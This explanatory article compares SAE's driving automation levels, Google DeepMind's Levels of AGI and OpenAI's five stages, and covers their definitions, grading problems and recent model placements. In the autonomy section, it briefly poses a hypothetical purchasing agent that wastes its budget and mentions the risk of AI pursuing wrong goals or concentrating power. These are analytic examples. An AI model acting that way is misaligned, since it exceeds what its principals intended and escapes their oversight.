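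In ordinary terms, Waymo's operating domain shrank to city streets. Strictly, though, the domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the feature for, and a government order doesn't change the design. SAE International separates legal limits from technical ones in a similar way when it discusses level 5, so a car that could drive anywhere but can't legally enter Canada still counts as level 5. Waymo's own withdrawal in other states comes closer to a change of domain, since a manufacturer may set the domain to manage risk. On either reading, Waymo stays at level 4, because a level 4 domain can be any size, even a single street.

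The level also doesn't indicate how safely the cars drive. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, which found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes over the miles its cars drove without a driver. For someone deciding whether to get in, this measure of performance is more useful than knowing that the car is Level 4. However, it is an average, and most miles have no roadworks, so it could be accurate even if the cars handle roadworks poorly. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

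### The level 3 handover

In 2019, Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized the definition of level 3. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, they argued that the definition takes too little account of the driver's actual authority and involvement.

Someone in a level 3 car may be reading when the alarm sounds. They then have to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel, possibly within several seconds. The definition of level 3 includes the expectation that they will respond appropriately. If the lumberjack effect holds for drivers, more automation will make them worse at taking over.

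SAE would answer that level 3 defines the person's role without predicting how well people perform it. Many makers could also add a backup that stops the car in its lane if nobody responds, but J3016 treats this as a separate function, outside the levels. The answer is consistent, but buyers also need to know what a car does when its driver fails to respond, and they can't learn that from the level. One level 3 car might stop in a live traffic lane, while another might usually reach the shoulder.

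### Whom the levels serve

Jack Stilgoe and Erik Stayton argued in 2020 that the levels suggest that automation advances in a straight line and replaces human tasks one by one, and that more automation is better. They also found that the scheme takes too little account of roads, infrastructure and the places where people use the cars. Other critics quoted by Kim and colleagues complain that J3016 describes driving from the vehicle's side and neglects cooperation between person and machine. The Defense Science Board made the same complaint about military levels.

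J3016 is a technical document intended for experts, as Kim and colleagues accept, and experts can read its warning that the levels aren't a ranking. But the guiding principles in the 2021 edition include being useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse", so it is fair to ask whether the public understands the levels.

In 2019, Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues at MIT's AgeLab, which studies how people use technology, reported that only levels 0 and 5 were clear to consumers. Every automated feature in the table above falls between those two levels. The researchers also tested other names and found that "assistive driving" worked better than "driver assistance", but they found no good name for levels 2, 3 or 4. An earlier AgeLab study, by Hillary Abraham and colleagues, found that a system's name influenced how much responsibility people thought it had.

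A separate European survey by Ilse Harms and colleagues found that 92% of consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car from a wide variety of brands, although no level 3 car had yet gone on sale in Europe. The levels may not have caused this belief. The survey asked about self-driving cars in general, and people could have picked up the idea from advertisements or product names. In a 2019 review of ten cars, four had "pilot" in the name of a level 2 feature.

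Owners may never see the levels, even in their car's manual. Kim and colleagues examined manuals for level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan, and found that manufacturers use their own product names instead of the levels. Specialists can also misapply the levels. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at level 1, but J3016 excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily. The feature they describe keeps the car centered in its lane, and would qualify as level 1 under another name.

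Confusion about who is supposed to watch the road can be fatal. In October 2025, a Changan car using driver assistance hit a broken-down truck on a Chinese expressway, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and City News Service reports that investigators named overreliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

Several organizations have tried simpler categories. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, for example, uses three: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. Kim and colleagues recommend describing the system's abilities and operating domain separately from the person's responsibilities, and giving the public a few plain-language modes. Their evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, and they admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to design. Still, separating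 the two descriptions would fix a problem that SAE's committee acknowledges.

### Why AI researchers copied the scheme

Morris and colleagues modeled Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI partly on the driving levels, which they credited with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress in self-driving cars. Engineers, journalists and lawmakers could use the same six numbers to describe very different machines, and they could look up the definition of each.

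The policy half of that argument has held up fairly well. China's new mandatory standards treat level 2 separately from levels 3 and 4 and make carmakers bear some of the legal responsibility at the higher levels. But policymakers at Kim and colleagues' workshop described a shift from levels to specific features and requirements when officials write detailed rules. The levels are also a poor guide to progress. Waymo added freeway driving and later lost it, but remained at level 4 throughout. The levels don't measure skill, so a company can improve its cars for years without changing level.

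## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which people and which tasks, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. Before proposing their own levels in November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions. To pass Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already qualified because they could handle so many subjects.

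Morris and colleagues didn't pick a winner. With the driving levels as one model, they laid out a series of levels that had room for several definitions. The chatbots of 2023 are near the bottom, OpenAI's definition is close to the top, and many older definitions match a level in between. They also drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. It needn't think like a person or be conscious.
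2. Measure both performance and generality.
3. Count cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones. A system doesn't need a body, but it does need metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential. A system that can do a job qualifies even if nobody uses it for that job.
5. Test with realistic tasks that people value, even when they are hard to score.
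6. Grade the whole path to AGI instead of defining a single finish line.

### The grid

The main scheme is a grid with six rows for levels of performance and two columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
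| 0: No AI | None specified | Calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
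| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, moved toy blocks in a simulated world in response to typed English instructions. Deep Blue and Stockfish play chess, AlphaGo plays Go, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A general system at level 2 is called "Competent AGI", and one at level 5 is called artificial superintelligence (ASI).

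Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until the authors renamed it "Exceptional", which they thought described the capability better. The cut-off stayed at the 99th percentile.

A general system's grade is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far above its grade on some of them. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They suggested that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks alongside the model.

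The grid is rough in several places. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it is at level 0 because it isn't AI. Level 0 means there is no AI, and the grid has no level for an AI system that does worse than an unskilled person.

"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, as Expert because its images are better than most people could draw. But Expert requires beating 90% of skilled adults, in this case people who can draw. That is much harder, especially for a program that often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The paper also says DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best results. It describes all these placements as approximate and says that firm ones will need a standard set of tests.

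### How many tasks must a system pass?

Morris and colleagues never set the share of tasks that a system must pass to earn a level. They require performance at that level on "most" tasks in one place and accept passing "the majority" of a future benchmark in another. They expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, but decline to adopt a rule such as 90%. In the 2025 revision, they still call this an open research question.

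The choice matters a great deal for a system with uneven abilities. Suppose testers give a hypothetical AI system ten tasks and compare it on each with adults who have the relevant skill, and it at least matches an unskilled person on all ten.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving contest mathematics problems | 99 | Exceptional |
| Writing software | 99 | Exceptional |
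| Translating a contract | 97 | Expert |
| Summarizing research | 95 | Expert |
| Drafting a business letter | 93 | Expert |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from written notes | 91 | Expert |
| Planning a household budget | 72 | Competent |
| Tutoring a beginner | 58 | Competent |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 38 | Emerging |
| Counting objects in a crowded photograph | 12 | Emerging |

The same ten scores support three different grades:

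- **50% of tasks:** the system needs five. It reaches the 90th percentile on six, so it is Expert AGI.
- **80% of tasks:** it needs eight. It reaches the 50th percentile on exactly eight, so it is Competent AGI.
- **90% of tasks:** it needs nine. Only eight reach the 50th percentile, so it is Emerging AGI.

A system's level depends on the list of tasks as much as on the share it must pass. If the testers split the photograph task into counting objects and reading signs, and the system does badly at both, it reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks out of eleven, or 73%. Under the 80% rule it drops from Competent to Emerging, although the system hasn't changed. "Levels of AGI" also asks whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If learning a new game were compulsory, this system would be Emerging under any of the three rules.

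Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) lean toward the strictest reading in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a later paper by some of the same researchers. They use "jaggedness" for the way AI models do very well at some hard tasks and badly at others that most people find simple. They write that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level. If the floor means the worst of the ten scores, the invented system is Emerging.

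Morris and colleagues defended a share below 100% on the grounds that people's abilities are uneven too, yet people are still considered generally intelligent. They also argued that once a system has passed a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, any undiscovered failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. This is reasonable for failures that are hard to find, but it doesn't address obvious weaknesses, such as trouble counting things in photographs.

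### Placing a late-2026 model

The leading models of late 2026 are an extreme case of the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, opens with what AI can do at its best. It cites formally verified progress that researchers made with AI's help on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. It also describes AI generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalized in Lean.

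The questions in Humanity's First Exam are very different. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if it was easy to explain, easy for people to answer without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The finished exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, so that a model can't pass by getting lucky on one wording.

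The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Part of the drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time on unrelated questions gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

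These scores probably make the models look worse than they are at easy questions in general, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already gotten wrong. Converting the scores to a level also requires scores from people for comparison. On tasks that almost everyone does well, a few mistakes lower a system's percentile a lot. If the typical adult gets 99% of such questions right, a model that gets 97% is below the 50th percentile, and so below Competent.

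Human scores do exist for some tests. In their jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues calculated how far two of Google's Gemini models were from the human average on AIME 2025, a contest for strong mathematics students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The formula is *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's scores are.

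| Model | AIME 2025: score and *z* | ARC-AGI-1: score and *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 of 15 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 41%, *z* = −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top 3% of contestants in the mathematics contest but the bottom 16% of puzzle solvers. On the grid, that is Expert in the contest and no better than Emerging on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro reached about the 99th percentile in the contest, just short of Exceptional, and the 68th on the puzzles, which is Competent. One new model removed a serious weakness, so a grade based on the lowest score can go out of date quickly. The source gives these figures to illustrate the arithmetic and doesn't convert them to levels. The two comparison groups also differ, since people who enter a mathematics contest are much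 better at mathematics than the average adult.

### What Google DeepMind has said since 2023

The September 2025 revision still lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as Emerging AGI, and still describes the leading models as of September 2023. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the revision also still marks Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

Shane Legg, a co-author of the levels, used a shorter scale in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Its three steps are minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do; full AGI, which can achieve everything the human mind can; and superintelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. No system had reached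 minimal AGI by the end of 2025.

A report by Genewein and colleagues comes closest to giving a new placement. Its co-authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both also co-wrote the levels paper. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI as equivalent to Competent AGI, and describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". That leaves the models of 2026 at Emerging AGI, the same level as the original ChatGPT.

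However, later papers use different comparison groups. Genewein and colleagues describe Competent AGI as "median human-level", without requiring that the humans have the skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal to score ten mental abilities separately, calls for a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It rates only hypothetical systems.

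The difference can be large. Suppose 5% of adults can write software. A system at the 50th percentile of programmers is Competent by the 2023 rule. It also beats the 95% of adults who can't program and half of the 5% who can, which puts it at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. If the same cut-offs applied to all adults, it would be Expert.

Google DeepMind's researchers also differ on whether a system may use tools during a test. Morris and colleagues left the question open in 2023 and thought the answer might depend on the task. The jaggedness paper compares the model alone with unaided people. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the people it is compared with the same tools. They admit that this can spoil a test, such as a memory test in which the system can look up a historical date. Humanity's First Exam uses single questions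 and answers so that the scores reflect the model and not the software around it.

A late-2026 model is therefore Emerging AGI if its worst abilities decide the grade, and probably Competent or higher if a bare majority of tasks is enough. Most of that disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar point about AGI claims, which tend to leave unstated which humans, tasks and conditions they refer to. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only one of five families of measurement supported it, and the family that includes Google DeepMind's levels did not. The test used sources from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The paper's warning about conflicts of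 interest is more useful, because Google DeepMind both sells AI models and wrote the scale that grades them.

The low grade can also make a model seem safer than it is. According to the jaggedness paper, models whose floor stays at Emerging are less likely to have large effects on society, safety or jobs, even if they are very strong in some areas. Yet Genewein and colleagues describe AI finding, confirming and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. The flaws would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. If the models that did this are still Emerging, their level is a poor guide to the harm or good they can do. The jaggedness paper partly acknowledges this by recommending that governments watch the peaks as well as the floor.

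### Only two kinds of generality

Generality can increase by degrees, but the grid allows only Narrow and General.

AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, is Narrow. A system that can do every kind of legal work but nothing else is presumably Narrow too, although it has a much wider range of skills. With enough other skills it would count as General, but "Levels of AGI" doesn't specify where the threshold is. The paper classes the chatbots of 2023 as Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple code, but as Emerging AGI overall. Whether a system counts as Narrow or General seems to depend as much on which tasks the assessor has in mind as on the system.

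They propose publishing the mixture of levels. For the invented system above, that could simply mean reporting that it is at least Competent on 80% of tasks, at least Expert on 60% and Exceptional on 20%. These figures give more information about the system's range than "General" does and avoid the need to choose a pass mark, though they still depend on the list of tasks.

### Tasks that no person can do

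Percentiles are much less informative for tasks that nobody can do than for tasks that many people do with varying success. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might read thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and that it would by definition outperform all humans at these tasks. But a system that correctly translated one whale call in a thousand would be useless, and it would still be rated Superhuman at the task, the same as a system that translated every call, because both outperform all humans.

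The *z* formula has a related problem. It divides by the standard deviation, which is zero if every person scores zero. To address this, the jaggedness paper caps scores, for example at three standard deviations above the human average. The cap keeps one extreme result from dominating a model's profile, but the two whale translators would still get the same score.

New mathematical proofs are an awkward case in between. An AI system that proves a famous conjecture has beaten all humans at that one problem, but this doesn't settle its level in mathematical research, because no one has given the system and a sample of mathematicians the same open problems and the same amount of time. In such a test, the system might solve three problems and fail at thirty that some specialist could solve in an afternoon.

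Ordinary tests have the opposite limitation. AIME has 15 questions, so full marks give a *z* of 2.50, or about the 99.4th percentile. If even one contestant gets full marks, no AI system can be rated Superhuman on that test, however good it is at mathematics.

The grid also does not distinguish among systems that outperform every human. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI: the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They chose 2010 to rule out the objection that the experts could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. This bar clearly separates ASI from a system slightly better than the best person, but it is a thought experiment that no one could run as a test.

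Genewein and colleagues look for a firmer foundation in the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could present, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score has no human comparison group and no split between narrow and general, so in principle it avoids both problems. However, nobody can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to explain what they mean by more and less intelligence.

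### From tool to agent

Morris and colleagues use a separate table of six autonomy levels to address how much a person should leave to the system, which the grid doesn't cover.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Authors' examples | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The human fully controls the task and automates routine parts | Search engine, grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
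| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Summarizing documents, generating code | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI are equal partners and agree on goals and tasks as they go | Training with a chess program, chatting with AI characters for fun | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it, gives feedback or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
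| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

"Agent" has a stricter meaning at level 5 than usual. A system that books a flight but asks for approval before paying is an AI agent in the ordinary sense, but it isn't at level 5.

*Levels of AGI* links the two schemes through "unlocking", meaning that a higher level of capability makes a higher level of autonomy practical but doesn't require anyone to use it. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will still need to switch the automation off for driving lessons and tests. Similarly, a law firm might have a system that can run a negotiation but use it only to check drafts.

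For most levels of autonomy, "Levels of AGI" gives one capability grade at which success is possible and another at which it is likely. For example, protein folding is possible with Exceptional Narrow AI, but an AI expert in general is likely to need Expert AGI. General systems can often unlock a level with a lower grade than narrow ones, because a general system with uneven abilities may be much better at the task than its overall grade suggests.

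"Levels of AGI" links each level of autonomy to different risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, and people who use it as a consultant may trust it too much. Level 4 could bring mass job losses, and at level 5 AI could pursue the wrong goals or concentrate power in a few hands. The same model can therefore create different risks in different roles, which is a good reason to keep autonomy out of the capability grid.

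When Morris and colleagues say that a capability level "unlocks" a level of autonomy, they are predicting which roles people will adopt successfully. Autonomy is a design decision, so a company can let even a weak model run unattended. So far the prediction looks too cautious. Coding agents already work through the night without supervision, although full autonomy was supposed to need Exceptional AGI and Google DeepMind has yet to declare even Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues partly answer this by saying that uneven capabilities may unlock more autonomy for the tasks a system is best at. But in that case, a coding agent's autonomy depends on how well it writes code, and knowing its overall AGI level adds little.

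### Who leads, and how skilled the AI is

The autonomy table is supposed to describe how people and AI work together, but some of its names and examples describe skill. "Expert" is the name of both a performance level and an autonomy level, and the protein-folding example shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. A biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses a protein, submits its sequence, receives a predicted shape and decides what to do with it. Because the biologist leads the work, AlphaFold is a consultant, or even a tool, by the table's own descriptions. The table seems to place it at level 4 because it predicts shapes so well.

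The chess example has the same problem in reverse. The best chess programs are Superhuman, but when a player trains with one, it is at level 3 because the player works with it interactively. If skill decided the level, these programs would be at least as high as AlphaFold.

"Levels of AGI" lists recommendation systems, which choose the next video or song, under "Consultant", where the AI acts only when a human asks, although many of these systems start the next video without being asked.

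Level 5 adds another property, because Morris and colleagues' definition of an agent assumes that it behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Suppose a company leaves two assistants to run its purchasing for a month. One buys what the company needs, and the other spends the budget on things nobody wants. Both had the same freedom, but only the first fits the definition. Someone investigating the second would want to record that it was fully autonomous, because its autonomy was part of what went wrong.

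Morris and colleagues don't discuss the protein-folding example further, but they say in general that capability and autonomy are correlated and that designers should consider both when they assess risk. They also endorse the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that a system can be highly automated while people keep a high degree of control over it. A modern camera, for instance, can set focus and exposure by itself while the photographer decides what to shoot and can override any setting. Such a system is hard to place on a table that runs from full human control to a fully autonomous AI.

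## OpenAI's five stages from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI's scale is much simpler than Google DeepMind's grid. It has five stages, each with a one-line description, and no percentiles. Executives showed it to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and news of it came out two days later, according to PYMNTS. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that senior leaders had drawn up the levels and planned to share them with investors. They called the scale a work in progress and wanted comments from employees, investors and the board. In a July 23 post quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), the company said it was developing levels to help "us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress".

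Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short labels for the stages from an OpenAI document, while Bloomberg's article describes some stages in more demanding terms.

| Stage | Label in OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can interact with people in conversation |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
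| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

A program that books one restaurant table fits the label for stage 3 but does far less than several days' work. A program that finds a useful paper for a chemist aids in invention without inventing anything.

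At the July meeting, OpenAI's leaders placed the company at stage 1 and close to stage 2. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that they thought showed human-like reasoning.

### What each stage adds

A battery maker could use AI at each of the five stages. A chatbot explains to a new employee why batteries overheat. A reasoner works out from test data which part of a particular battery is at fault. An agent orders replacement parts, books the test equipment and spends several days running trials. An innovator comes up with a chemistry nobody has tried. At stage 5, AI does the work of the whole company, from buying lithium to answering complaints.

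Stage 1 adds conversation, and stage 2 adds performance at solving problems. Stage 3 adds agency and, if the work goes on for days, autonomy. Stage 4 again adds performance, now on problems with no known answer. Stage 5 adds coordination of many jobs and some generality, since a company needs accountants as well as engineers.

These are different properties, and a system can have a later one without an earlier one. A program that designs new battery chemistries but can't hold a conversation would be an innovator that fails stage 1. The list makes more sense as a forecast of the order in which OpenAI's systems will gain these abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our best guess roughly of the order of things" in a November 2024 interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*.

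### Testing the forecast

On September 18, 2024, Altman said that a new model, o1, was taking OpenAI from stage 1 to the beginning of stage 2. Unlike earlier models, o1 planned its approach before answering. He also predicted that stage 2 would lead to stage 3 "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). OpenAI rated o1's dangers separately, on a safety scorecard.

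By October Altman was more confident, telling developers that OpenAI had "clearly got to level two". The commentary video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* includes that statement and some evidence for and against it. A mathematics professor reported that a smaller o1 model had found a correct proof more elegant than the human one. But an early version of o1 scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a set of 80 difficult research programming problems. The presenter thought SciCode was a better test of stage 4. The reported descriptions of the stages include no test or pass mark, so it is hard to say who was right. Axios had warned in July that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI.

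Stage 3 came soon afterwards, at least by its short label. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click, type and scroll in its own web browser (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). One of its researchers described the project as removing "one more bottleneck on our path toward AGI", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025). *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator'*, a launch report on a minor website, says that Altman called it the beginning of level 3. In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT.

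OpenAI released o1 about 22 months after ChatGPT, but Operator only four months after o1. Altman's prediction of a quick step from stage 2 to stage 3 was therefore a good one.

Altman had expected the move from stage 3 to stage 4 to be much harder and to need some fairly large new ideas. By the Y Combinator interview, a hackathon demonstration had weakened that view. A startup had used o1 with design software to gradually improve a wing section, from a shape that couldn't fly to one with competitive lift. Garry Tan, who runs the startup funder Y Combinator, thought this sounded like stage 4. If aiding in invention is enough to qualify, stage 4 arrived a few months before Operator.

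### Did invention depend on action?

A much stronger case of invention came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, but other arrangements of 100 points have more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, staying below *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> for any fixed *ε* above zero once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed *ε*, arbitrarily large sets of points break this limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

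Operator had come out 16 months earlier, so the stages arrived in the predicted order, but that doesn't mean the proof needed an agent. Solving a problem about points on a plane doesn't require booking a laboratory or buying anything, and mathematicians can check the answer by reading it. The only part of stage 3 that might have helped is the ability to keep working on one task for a long time.

The wing section was different, because the model needed design software to find out whether each change had helped. A new drug would need laboratory work and trials on patients. OpenAI's order therefore suits chemistry and engineering better than mathematics, where a system could become an innovator without being much of an agent.

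The order also depends on how good an agent has to be to count as stage 3. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They launched in September 2026 and opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). They are closer than Operator to an assistant that acts for its user over several days. If stage 3 requires something like Dots, that stage came after the unit distance proof.

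Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had set a stricter standard in 2024. He said reliable agents would have to wait for GPT-6, then two generations away, according to The Decoder. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the same month as Dots, which fits his forecast, although the launch date doesn't show that the agents were reliable.

Altman seems to have a high standard for stage 4 as well, and apparently did not think the famous unit distance proof was enough on its own to meet it. In August 2026, three months after that result, he still expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model that could invent new things in a meaningful way, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).

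### Do many agents make an organization?

Altman has called stage 5 "slightly amorphous" and described it as the innovator's work at the scale of a whole company. Tan suggested that a group of agents that work together and correct one another is already a very small organization. But Altman's description of stage 3 also includes agents working together, so teamwork alone can't distinguish stage 5 from stage 3.

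OpenAI showed this kind of teamwork to TIME magazine in the summer of 2026. Sixteen agents split a research-level mathematics problem into parts, worked on them separately and assembled a possible proof. Infobae's account doesn't describe them choosing the problem, paying for the computers or deciding what to do if the proof failed. Most organizations make such decisions all the time, so sixteen agents with one assignment are more like a project team than an organization.

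The label for stage 5 refers to the work of an organization and does not specify how many agents do it. One very capable system could run a translation agency alone, while a thousand agents that only translate sentences would still need someone to find customers and send invoices. The label also does not specify the size of the organization, and a system that can run a bakery may be far from able to run a hospital.

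One rough measure of progress is that OpenAI's research department was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. People still set priorities, judged results and decided what to release, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

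### AGI and the Microsoft agreement

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work. The five stages were supposed to lead to AGI, but AGI isn't one of them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage 6. The Decoder matched the charter's definition to stage 5.

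That match is loose, because an AI system could satisfy the charter by being better than people at most individual jobs, yet fail stage 5 because it is bad at coordinating them. A system could also reach stage 5 by doing all the work of one translation agency, but not satisfy the charter because it is useless for most of the economy. Unlike stage 5, the charter sets a standard for performance across a wide range of work, as the Google DeepMind grid does.

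For years, the definition of AGI also affected a lot of money. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had rights only to systems OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Goldman pointed out that reaching AGI would therefore work to OpenAI's advantage.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they amended the agreement again (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026).

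An outside panel was a much stronger check than the five stages, because OpenAI decides for itself which stage it has reached. But since April the company's payments to Microsoft haven't depended on the panel's verdict, so OpenAI's leaders could talk about AGI that summer without affecting them.

### 80% of what?

Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). He added that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

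Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, published in TIME on August 26, 2026, includes interviews with OpenAI's leaders. Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the head of research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae describes Chen's figure as an internal estimate and notes that no universal scale exists for measuring progress toward AGI.

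The figure could mean several things:

- **Stages completed.** Four stages out of five is 80%. But the stages are only ranks, and renumbering the last one as 10 would turn the same progress into 40%.
- **Time.** OpenAI began work in January 2016. If the first 80% took until August 2026, the rest would take until about April 2029, which contradicts Altman's forecast.
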